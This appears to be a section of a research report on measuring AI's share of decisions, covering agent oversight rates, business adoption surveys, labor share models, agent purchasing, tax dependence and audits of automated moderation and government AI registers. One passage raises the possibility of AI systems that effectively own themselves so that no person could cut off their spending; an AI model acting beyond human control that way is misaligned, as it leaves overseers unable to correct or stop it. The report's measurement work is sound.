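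Users can stop a bad action by refusing to approve it or by interrupting the agent. New users who see a request before every action can refuse, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they turn the requests off, they can intervene only by interrupting. The two trends are therefore partly the same change, from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in. Checking each step also becomes impractical as agents do more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even for the company's non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week.

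The interruptions aren't enough to show that oversight stayed as strong. Only 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input however closely users supervise. In the 91% of turns without an interruption, the user may have been watching closely or not at all. To tell whether oversight weakened, researchers would need to know how many bad actions users missed, which neither rate measures.

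Anthropic warns that the pattern may not extend beyond programming, where people can test the output by running it. An official can't test a benefit decision that way. Experience also doesn't lead to more delegation everywhere. On Claude.ai, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to give directive instructions, and more likely to work through a task with Claude.

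The approval series no longer works as a measure of trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on most plans use an automated check instead of manual approval unless the user has chosen otherwise. A later jump in sessions without manual approval would mostly reflect the new default.

### How OpenAI divides up the same activity

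OpenAI uses different categories for ChatGPT messages. According to its *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages in 2025 were "asking", 40% "doing" and 11% "expressing", which covers personal reflection and play. "Doing" means getting ChatGPT to produce something, such as a draft, a plan or a program. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT this way at work as outside it.

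People delegate many decisions to AI through "asking" messages, not only through "doing" messages. Someone who asks whether a chest pain needs a doctor, and stays at home because ChatGPT said it didn't, has let AI make a serious decision. "Doing" can involve almost no delegation, as when a person tells ChatGPT what an email should say and has it write the email. To measure delegation, OpenAI would have to know what people did after they read the answer, which chat logs rarely show.

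OpenAI's newest data, published in October 2026 in *ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, cover 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can compare these figures with other economic statistics, but not directly with Anthropic's automation share, because the two companies classify conversations under different schemes.

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studies how people use the agent Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code. In the first half of 2026, the number of active users grew more than fivefold, and the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Each week, more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point. People are handing over larger pieces of work, and someone who runs three agents has less attention for each. But the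 paper measures the size of the tasks, and a person can still make the main choices in a very large task.

### The work that never reaches a log

Usage indices can't measure AI's share of decisions because they don't include the total number of decisions made with or without AI. If directive conversations rise from 27% to 39% of all Claude conversations, we learn how people's use of Claude changed, but not what fraction of the world's letters, diagnoses or loan decisions involves Claude.

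Anthropic has tried a partial remedy for scientific research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports Anthropic's finding that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and its estimate that data analysis takes up 27.6% of their working time. Data analysis therefore has a somewhat larger share of their Claude use than of their working time. These percentages could be the same whether Claude took part in 2% or 80% of the researchers' data analysis. Measuring Claude's share would require a sample of their work that includes what they did without AI.

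### What business surveys count

Official surveys start from a defined population. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys roughly 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, asking whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, 24.6% of all employers said yes, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

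Other sources give much higher figures for 2026. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the Census survey with two of them. Ramp, a business payments company, found that 55.9% of the American businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

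Much of the disagreement comes from which businesses each source covers. The Census counts a shop with three employees and a bank with 50,000 as one business each, while more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp's data cover only businesses in its own transaction records. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) also relies on payment data, so its phrase "more than half of all businesses" needs some caution. Payment data also omit free products and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

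Weighting can change the result of a single survey. In late 2025 and early 2026, 18% of American firms used AI, but the figure was 32% when Census researchers weighted firms by employment, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. Even the weighted figure isn't the share of workers who use AI, because a firm's 10,000 employees are all counted even if only one of them uses it.

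A yes is also weak evidence of how much a firm uses AI. The executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. An adoption rate of 69% is therefore compatible with people making nearly all of a firm's decisions.

Survey results are hard to compare when the questions change. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services"; it then began asking about "any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026. Those two figures don't show how much of the rise was real. The rise to about 40% by October 2026 is easier to trust because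 the wording stayed the same.

In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again. To comply with an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". In Kent Applied's figures, the rate for all businesses barely moved, from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%. The rate among health care and social assistance businesses immediately fell by three percentage points. That could easily be noise rather than confusion about the new term, because the sector's rate had also fallen by three points between two surveys in early 2026, when the wording hadn't changed.

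A few surveys ask whether AI replaces people. In the Census research, two-thirds of the firms using AI said it mainly augmented their workers' tasks, and 2% said it had reduced jobs. In June 2025, 4.5% of American adults told the Census Bureau they had used AI instead of hiring a person, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). Questions about job cuts can miss much of the replacement, since firms can also use AI instead of hiring. People at the 58 companies interviewed for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) described few layoffs but less hiring.

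None of these questions is about decisions. A statistical agency could measure AI's share of decisions much more directly by asking each firm about one kind, such as refunding a customer or shortlisting a job applicant. It would ask how many of these decisions the firm made last month, how many were made by software without human review, and how many times an employee overturned the software's recommendation. Small firms might have to estimate, but the answers would include the total number of decisions, which is needed to calculate AI's share and is missing from AI companies' logs.

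## Measuring AI's share of output, income and spending

National accounts are the official statistics on what a country produces, earns and spends, including through work done without computers. They provide a total against which to compare AI's part, which AI companies' logs lack. One such total, gross domestic income, adds up everything people and firms earn from production. Employees' pay and benefits make up the labor share. Most of the rest, including profits, interest and rent, goes to the owners of buildings, machines, software and firms, and economists call it the capital share. Self-employed people's earnings combine labor and capital income.

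### Where AI's earnings appear

These accounts have no separate line for AI. Suppose an insurer pays its claims handlers $1 million a year, then replaces them with an AI service that costs $200,000. The AI company pays $60,000 of this to its staff, and the other $140,000 covers its computers and profit. If the insurer doesn't change its prices, its profit rises by $800,000. In total, $940,000 a year has shifted from labor income to capital income.

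An analyst could put AI's earnings at $140,000 (what the AI company's owners get), $200,000 (what the insurer pays for AI) or $940,000 (everything that moved from workers to owners). The accounts don't show which figure to use, because the insurer's extra $800,000 looks like any other insurance profit. If competition then forces the insurer to cut its premiums by $800,000, that money drops out of the income figures and customers gain through lower prices. Publishing AI's share of GDP as a separate category, as Kulveit and colleagues propose, requires a rule for such cases.

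### Three measures of the same economy

Economists often analyse automation with a task-based model, the best-known version of which is by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In the model, producing anything takes many tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Firms give each task to workers or to capital, whichever is cheaper. Once AI can do a task more cheaply than people, the entire payment for it moves from wages to capital income, even if the firm saves very little.

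Two effects increase demand for labour. Lower costs let the economy produce more, which raises demand for the tasks people still do, and firms create new tasks that need people. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that new tasks appeared about as fast as existing ones were automated from 1947 to 1987, but at only about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017.

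The model suggests three ways to measure AI's part in the economy: the share of tasks AI does, the share of income AI capital earns, and the share of output that depends on AI, meaning the part that would disappear if people had to do AI's tasks again. These can be very far apart. If all of AI's tasks have one price and all of people's tasks have another, spending on each group is proportional to:

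**number of tasks × price^(1−σ)**

The symbol σ (sigma) stands for how easily buyers can substitute one task for another. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the others.

Suppose AI does 60% of tasks at one hundredth of the human price. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, AI's tasks have a weight of 0.6 × 0.01^0.5 = 0.06 and people's tasks have a weight of 0.4, so AI's share of spending is 0.06 ÷ 0.46, or 13%. If σ is 2, the weight of AI's tasks is 0.6 × 0.01^(−1) = 60, and AI's share is 60 ÷ 60.4, or 99%.

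| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI does | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| AI's share of spending | 13% | 60% | 99% |
| Output lost if people did AI's tasks at the human price | 79% | 94% | 98% |

(The last row assumes that wages and total spending stay the same.)

σ is low when tasks must be done together. An operation takes both surgery and record-keeping, so a hospital still needs the surgeon even when record-keeping is almost free. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold cut in the price of AI's work leads buyers to use only ten times as much of it relative to people's work, so their relative spending on it falls to a tenth. σ is high when one task can replace another, as when a family drops its private tutor and uses far more AI tutoring instead. At σ = 2, the same price cut leads buyers to use 10,000 times as much of AI's work relative to people's, and relative spending on it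 rises a hundredfold.

If σ is 0.5, AI's share of income falls as AI gets cheaper. Another hundredfold price cut would reduce that share from 13% to 1.5%, even though output would depend slightly more on AI. Tap water similarly takes up little of a household's budget, but nobody can do without it. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which traces back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, but other estimates of σ are above 1. A low income share for AI is therefore weak evidence that an economy could do without it.

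The spending share also overstates what AI capital earns when some of the money goes to people, such as the $60,000 for the AI company's staff. None of the three measures counts decisions. AI could do 60% of the tasks while people choose everything the economy makes, or it could do very few tasks but make most of the decisions.

### A record low for labor

National accounts have no separate line for AI, so analysts look for its effects in the labor share. In the United States, employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since 1929. Fortune (2026) gives 51.4% for the same quarter of 2025 and 58% for 1980. The drop of 1.8 percentage points in a year is about twelve times the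 average annual decline between 1980 and 2025, although later revisions to the data may account for part of it.

Other labor share series have different levels. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for businesses outside farming fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since it began in 1947 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Korinek and colleagues start their model at 60%, the level that Kulveit and colleagues give for the past century. Most of the ten-point gap between that 60% and the latest 49.6% comes from different definitions.

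Long (2026) argues in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* that commentators have misread the federal data as showing that gains increasingly go to shareholders, since wages and salaries are only one part of national income. Gross domestic income also includes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, and a rise in that rent lowers labor's share without giving shareholders anything. Tabarrok (2026) adds in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* that the statistics may count some business owners' labor income as capital income. Anyone using labor's share as an indicator should therefore follow one series over time and check whether profits rose when the share fell. Fortune reports that corporate profits did rise, from 6% of gross domestic income in 1980 to nearly 12% in late 2025.

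Most of the decline in the US labor share came before today's AI. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, mentions technological change, higher markups and the rise of "superstar" firms.

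The New York economists also tested whether the fall in labor's share since the pandemic was unusual. They separated the effect of output moving towards industries with a lower labor share from the effect of labor's share falling within each industry. Falls within industries explained all of the change between 2019 and 2024, as they had after the previous two recessions, and the timing resembled that of older business cycles. The economists found little evidence that labor's share would behave differently in future. But this test can't rule out AI as a cause, because AI that replaced workers in every industry at once would also lower labor's share within each one. The data also end just as companies were starting to use language models widely.

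*Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that output grew 1.7% in the second quarter of 2026 while hours worked rose only 0.3%, and that pay did not keep up after inflation. The article quotes Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, who attributes the productivity gains mainly to years of older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. He thinks AI has so far mostly helped large firms pull ahead of small ones.

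The timing of the decline allows a rough check on these explanations. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the Bureau's measure has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. So about seven to ten of the eleven percentage points lost since 2000 were lost before language models could have affected the measure.

The task model gives an estimate of how much AI contributed to the recent fall in the labor share. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14% of people's work in mid-2026, weighted by pay, and assume that people actually used AI for a tenth of that work, so AI was doing or assisting with 1.4% of all work. The paper's formula implies that this lowered the labor share by 0.2 to 0.8 points from its 2024 level, depending on how much of the AI use replaces workers. Even 0.8 points is less than half of the fall over the past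 year. The real effect could be larger, because the 14% is a conservative figure from late 2025 and the estimate of how much AI use replaces workers comes partly from Anthropic's usage index. Still, AI would have to be several times more important than these inputs suggest to explain most of the recent fall.

### AI's part in growth

The same inputs give an estimate of AI's contribution to productivity. Under Hulten's theorem, a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by roughly the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy. For mid-2026, the calculation is 0.6 (labor's share of income) × 0.14 (the work AI affects) × 0.10 (how often people use it there) × 0.45 (the saving each time, on a logarithmic scale). This gives a total gain of about 0.4% since 2024, or 0.25% with the lower saving of 0.30. By comparison, output per hour rose 2.1% in a single year,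 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Much larger numbers usually measure spending on AI rather than output from it. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, cites a White House report that AI investment had raised American GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. A new data centre counts towards GDP even if its computers sit idle. An imported server adds to investment, but national accountants subtract it as an import, so its net contribution to GDP is zero. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers reached an annual pace of $450 billion in 2026, up from around $50 billion a year through 2023. An estimate of AI's part in growth that counts the investment but ignores the imports will be far too high.

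Some of AI's benefits never enter GDP. If someone uses a free chatbot to plan a garden or understand a diagnosis, the national accounts record almost nothing.

Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute, compare three scenarios for the years to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. The scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it saves and how often it replaces a worker. The middle two rows below follow from the paper's equations and results, and correspond to the income and output measures described earlier.

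| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's former work that AI does or assists with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of income that AI capital earns | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| Share of GDP that would not exist without AI | 2% | 8% | 24% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the capital share rises by 15 points, but only about 12 of these come from AI that has replaced workers. The other three come from older kinds of capital, such as buildings and machines, because the boom raises their returns too. So even with a perfect model of automation, we could not infer AI's income directly from the capital share.

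Workers' combined income in this scenario is about the same as it would be without AI, because their share of income is a quarter smaller but the economy is a third larger. However, a large amount of income shifts between groups of workers. Total pay in office, sales, professional and management jobs is 31% lower, and total pay in other jobs is higher by nearly the same amount.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how people would use it. When the researchers put each person's answers into the model, the median labor share for 2030 was 57%, close to the substantial scenario.

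The results depend heavily on how fast firms can add computers and other capital. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more and workers keep less. In the extreme scenario, average wages are 10% higher than they would be without AI under the main assumption, but 9% lower if capital responds much more slowly. The model also leaves out fast progress in robotics. Fortune (2026) criticises it for calculating GDP from supply alone, without accounting for whether people who have lost their wages could afford what the economy makes. Including either factor could reduce labor's share or total output below the table's figures.

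### When an AI agent does the buying

Income figures record who gets money, but influence over production also depends on who decides how to spend it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over some of consumers' choices, along with firms' decisions about suppliers and investments. An analyst could measure this as the share of total purchases, by value, that AI agents make, but would need to specify whether "make" means choosing what to buy or paying for it.

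Suppose a family spends €3,000 a month. Its AI agent pays the €1,200 rent under a lease the family signed, reorders €400 of groceries from the family's list, and spends €300 on a weekend away after picking the town and the hotel. The agent has paid for 63% of the family's spending but chosen only 10% of it. A bank or card company could easily report the 63%, because its records show which payments came from an agent. To find the 10%, researchers would have to ask what the family had specified in advance.

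Payment records can also miss AI's influence. If an assistant shows someone a single pair of running shoes and the person taps "buy", the record shows a human purchase, even though the assistant chose the only option the person saw. Shops could estimate how often this happens by randomly changing which product an assistant lists first and counting how many customers buy it.

The denominator needs as much care as the numerator. A few thousand agents reselling computing time to each other could generate an enormous volume of purchases without changing what any household gets. Counting only final purchases, as GDP does, excludes these resales. It also excludes stock trades. If those were counted, the ones made by trading algorithms would outweigh all other purchases.

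Researchers should also record whose money an agent spends and who can stop it. A family whose agent buys its groceries can cancel the agent's card. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, in which case no person could cut off their spending. Even a small amount of spending by such systems would matter more than a large amount of automated grocery shopping.

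### Who pays for the government

The rentier-state argument connects these economic figures to political influence. If governments heed the people whose work and taxes they need, workers lose leverage as the state comes to rely on AI profits. Irwin and colleagues cite research finding that taxes on labor are governments' largest source of revenue. The share of tax revenue that comes from wages is therefore a plausible indicator of how much a government still needs its workers.

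Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. Without AI, GDP is 100, workers earn 60 and pay 18 in tax, and owners earn 40 and pay 6. Workers provide 75% of the revenue. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP is 132. Workers still earn about 60 and pay 18, but owners earn about 73 and pay 11. Total revenue rises from 24 to 29, and workers' share of it falls to 62%.

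If workers stopped paying taxes, this government would lose the same amount as before but have nearly twice as much left. So workers' bargaining position is weaker even though neither their income nor their tax bill has changed. But NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) notes that very fast growth could produce a lot of tax revenue to support people AI has hurt. The rentier-state argument is about whether the government would still have a reason to spend it on them.

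Irwin and colleagues quote a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from labor taxes, as a share of GDP:

**labor share ÷ (1 + ε × labor share)**

ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling falls from 46% of GDP at a labor share of 60% to 37% at a labor share of 45%. Both ceilings are well above what governments normally collect from wages. A government could therefore become much less dependent on workers before it had trouble raising money from them, so a budget crisis would be a late sign of that change.

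Consumption taxes make the indicator harder to calculate. The sales tax on food depends on people's work when they buy the food with wages, but when they buy it with state benefits, the government is collecting back some of its own money. Statisticians could divide consumption taxes by the source of households' income and attribute only the part paid from wages to labor.

The evidence from oil states is too weak to support the argument. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, monarchies that have spent oil money on public jobs, subsidies and healthcare. They better fit a narrower version of the argument, that citizens can be comfortable and still have little say over the government. Norway is a counterexample even to this version, since it was a democracy before it found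 oil and has remained one. A falling labor share of tax revenue shows that a government needs its workers less, but its response may depend on its existing institutions.

### Who owns the capital

Critics can reply that capital income belongs to people too. If every citizen owned an equal part of the insurer and the AI company in the earlier example, the $940,000 that moved from wages to profits would come back to citizens as dividends. The claims handlers would lose more in wages than they gained in dividends, but citizens as a whole would be no poorer. If a few hundred people owned both companies, the labor share would fall by the same amount, but the $940,000 would go to those owners. An indicator of the capital share should therefore also show how widely capital is owned.

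Ownership of capital in the United States is far from equal. An economist quoted by S&P Global (2026) says the rewards of growth increasingly go to corporate profits and the high-income households that own stocks. Governments could change this through taxes and transfers, or by giving people a stake in the capital. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes the taxation and ownership of capital among possible responses.

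In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep the incomes of workers in the affected occupations where they would have been without AI, and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off. That is roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people. No government has made transfers on this scale in response to a new technology.

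Compensating workers takes a larger share of the gains if AI replaces many workers but saves firms little and capital is scarce. In one such case in the paper, GDP rises by 7%, but compensating the affected workers would take 84% of the gain. Voters would then have to win most of the benefit of AI back from its owners, which is much harder politically than redistributing part of a large gain.

Dividends, transfers or a basic income could also keep people rich without preserving their influence, which is the relative form of loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A dollar buys the same amount whether it comes from wages, dividends or transfers, but each source of income gives people different leverage. Workers can threaten to stop working, and shareholders can vote on who runs the company, although small shareholders have very little say. People who live on transfers have nothing comparable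 to withhold, so their economic position depends on whether their votes can still change what the government pays them.

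## Auditing official and commercial decisions made without human review

Economic statistics can show how much of a country's income people receive as transfers, but not who or what decided that a particular family should get one. To find that out, an auditor has to examine individual decisions, such as those on benefit claims, insurance payouts and job applications. Organisations seldom publish the necessary case records, so most of the public evidence comes from databases and registers that governments set up to supervise platforms and AI systems.

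### How to audit an office

The auditor first lists every system that affects the decisions being audited. A manager's list may be incomplete, because people don't always think of a purchased risk score or a spreadsheet formula as AI. Contracts, software invoices and conversations with the staff who handle cases help fill the gaps. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for an American federal body that advises agencies on procedure, also puts tracking before auditing.

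Next, the auditor obtains a log with one row per case, including cases handled without software. Each row should show what the system recommended, when a person first opened the file, what that person changed, how the case ended and whether anyone appealed. The auditor can then sort the cases into three classes. A case is fully automated if nobody looked at the file before the decision took effect, AI-recommended if a person saw both the file and a system's proposal, and human if the person who decided saw no AI output.

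Organisations often apply such labels themselves, so the auditor has to test them. Suppose an insurer handled 50,000 claims last year. The auditor draws 200 at random from each class and uses access records and interviews to work out what happened to each one.

| Insurer's label | Claims | What the auditor finds in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 30,000 | A person had looked at the file in 2% of cases |
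| AI-recommended | 15,000 | Nobody had opened the file in 30% of cases |
| Human | 5,000 | The person deciding had seen an AI proposal in 10% of cases |

The insurer labeled 60% of claims as fully automated. Counting 98% of the first class and 30% of the second gives a corrected total of 33,900 claims, or 68%. At these sample sizes, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way.

The last step is to report the shares by stake and by outcome. Suppose the insurer paid 45,000 claims and refused 5,000, and software alone made 33,000 of the payments and 900 of the refusals. The software made 73% of the payments but only 18% of the refusals. If the totals stayed the same the next year but the software made 30,900 payments and 3,000 refusals, its overall share would still be 68%, but its share of refusals would have risen to 60%. An auditor who published only the overall share would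 miss the change that matters most to claimants.

### Europe's database of moderation decisions

The fullest public record of this kind covers content moderation. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records should preserve, calls these statements the most developed existing record of individual decisions with prescribed content. Online platforms must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier transparency reports gave only totals over six months or more.

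The European Commission's *API and Schema* requires a platform to state what it restricted, whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's own terms, and whether the case began with a complaint or on the platform's own initiative. Two other compulsory fields record whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

An auditor would want to know the outcome of any appeal, but the schema has no field for it. The schema records the dates of the post and the restriction but not the times, so an auditor cannot distinguish a decision made in two seconds from one made after six hours. It also has no field for the type of automation. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) notes that platforms mostly find terrorist and copyrighted material by matching uploads against known files. Matching a video to a list that people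 drew up involves much less delegation than having a model judge whether a joke is hateful, but a platform can label both as fully automated.

The denominator is also incomplete because platforms file statements only when they restrict something. If software examines a million posts and removes a thousand, the database contains the thousand removals but not the 999,000 decisions to leave a post up.

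In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, filed by 367 platforms, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. That share is a poor measure of automation on social media because many of the statements concern shopping listings. Google Shopping alone filed 67.8% of all statements in the database's first 100 days, and *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, an independent compilation of the data, still attributes hundreds of millions of statements a month to its product delistings. If a company with two-thirds of the statements changed its label from "partially" to "fully" automated, the overall share would rise by up to 67 percentage points.

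Shares for individual platforms are more useful. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own transparency reports for the same period. The two sources should describe the same activity. The table shows five of the eight platforms.

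| Platform | Statements filed | How the platform labelled its decisions | Conflict with its own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 million | None fully automated | The report describes extensive automated moderation |
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | The report counts 259 million actions on TikTok's own initiative, against 169 million in the database |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partially automated | The report gives a very high share of solely automated actions |
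| Instagram | 53 million | None fully automated | The report describes extensive automated moderation |
| X | 0.2 million | Almost none automated | The report counts 21 million own-initiative actions, and the database has none |

### How far to trust the labels

Much of the conflict comes from the word "partially". Meta reported in 2023 that it had automatically removed 94% of the offending content on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, yet it labelled none of its decisions as fully automated. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, suggest that Meta may have avoided the "fully automated" label because its staff check the accuracy of its systems, but they disagree with that choice because nobody at Meta takes part in the individual removal. In the terms of the insurer's audit, Meta would be treating a periodic check on the software as a review of the case.

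The choice of label greatly affects the result. According to the labels, software alone made about 27% of the decisions on the four largest platforms in the table. If Pinterest's partially automated decisions counted as fully automated, the share would be 56%, with no change in how any platform moderates. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that the Commission give platforms explicit definitions of the three labels.

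An auditor can check some "automated" and "manual" labels against how quickly the platform made the decision. Papaevangelou and Votta studied 439 million statements from the database's first four months and found that automated decisions tended to come soon after the post, while manual ones often took longer. X, however, labels practically all its decisions as manual but dates them to the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. In its 2023 transparency report, X had attributed 74% of its two million actions against accounts to automated means.

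Some decisions never reach the database. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported 30 million own-initiative actions against users' content, but the database has only 170,000. LinkedIn and Snapchat also reported more than 25 times as many such actions as they filed. The missing decisions may differ from the recorded ones, so an analyst can't assume the same share was automated.

Platforms also report how well their automated systems work, but high accuracy doesn't mean that a system catches most violations. YouTube reported 99% accuracy for its moderation of users' content and a recall (the share of real violations caught) of 0.15%. Both figures could be true, because if 1,000 of 100,000 posts break the rules, a system that flags one of them and nothing else is 99% accurate.

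Comparing a platform with itself over time avoids some of these problems. TikTok labelled 92% of its decisions as fully automated in late 2023 and 91% in late 2025, and Pinterest's partially automated share went from 98% to 99%. These platforms had apparently automated most of their moderation before the database existed, so the database can't show when they did so. The steady figures also don't rule out a change in the software they use. If TikTok had replaced simple matching with models that interpret what people mean, the software would have much more discretion, but TikTok would still label its decisions as fully automated.

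### The American inventory

Governments mostly publish lists of systems rather than records of decisions. The 2025 edition of the United States' annual inventory of federal AI uses contains 3,611, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The increase from 2024 is uncertain because sources use different totals for that year. Global Government Forum puts it at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%.

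Some of the growth comes from better reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to fuller reporting of research uses rather than a major change in what the agency does. The inventory also lists plans and abandoned projects. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were pilots or not yet deployed, and FedScoop reports that about 9% had been retired.

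The largest known omissions are in defence, intelligence and policing. The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, doesn't cover AI in national security systems or most research uses. The Justice Department said its list was incomplete because it had withheld some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

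The inventory's "high-impact" category comes closest to measuring delegation. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, and it has 445 entries, or 12% of the total. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* shows that the share varies widely between departments. It is 59% at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security, but the Department of Health and Human Services gave the label to only two of its nearly 450 uses.

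One of that department's tools processes reports about the safety of children released from government care. In 2024 the department listed a tool that would recommend which reports to handle first, and classed it as affecting safety. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool under a different title. The new entry mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and the department concluded that the tool was not high-impact. The inventory doesn't show whether the department removed the prioritizing function or only left it out of the description.

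Agencies have a practical reason to avoid labeling a system high-impact. They had until April 2026 to test high-impact systems, assess their effects and meet other requirements, or else stop using them. FedScoop found that some agencies met the deadline by finishing the work, while others reclassified their systems. By matching entries across years, Brookings had already found 32 that agencies downgraded between 2024 and 2025. For more than half of these, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. A falling number of high-impact uses could therefore mean that agencies delegated less to AI, or only that they read the definition more narrowly.

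Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether a system is part of a decision-making process than whether it is the principal basis for the decision. The broader test would leave agencies less room to exclude systems, but it would also cover tools that barely affect the result. An indicator could include separate totals for the two tests.

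### Britain, the Netherlands and the trouble with counting systems

Britain and the Netherlands publish registers that describe each algorithm in more detail, including its purpose and people's role in its use. Their main weakness is missing entries. The British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the government made publication compulsory for central departments. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 public bodies about their AI in 2024 and learned of 433 systems, of which only 5% were in the Dutch register. Asking each body directly, as the court did, is the first step of the audit procedure.

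Even a complete register would not show AI's share of decisions, because each system counts as one entry no matter how many cases it handles. The Department of Health and Human Services receives hundreds of the child-safety reports a day, so the tool that handles them could process tens of thousands of cases a year. The same department plans to have generative AI do a first round of scoring on scholarship essays, but that system was not yet in use.

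Registers count systems because their purpose is supervision. A regulator needs to know that a tool exists, who is responsible for it and whether anyone has tested it, and an official can supply this once a year on a form. Case records are harder to publish because they contain personal data and are often kept in old databases that the AI team doesn't run. But agencies could add three totals to each entry without revealing anyone's identity: how many cases the system handled last year, how many decisions in those cases took effect before anyone opened the file, and how many were later reversed by officials. These totals would give a rough measure of how much agencies delegate to each system.

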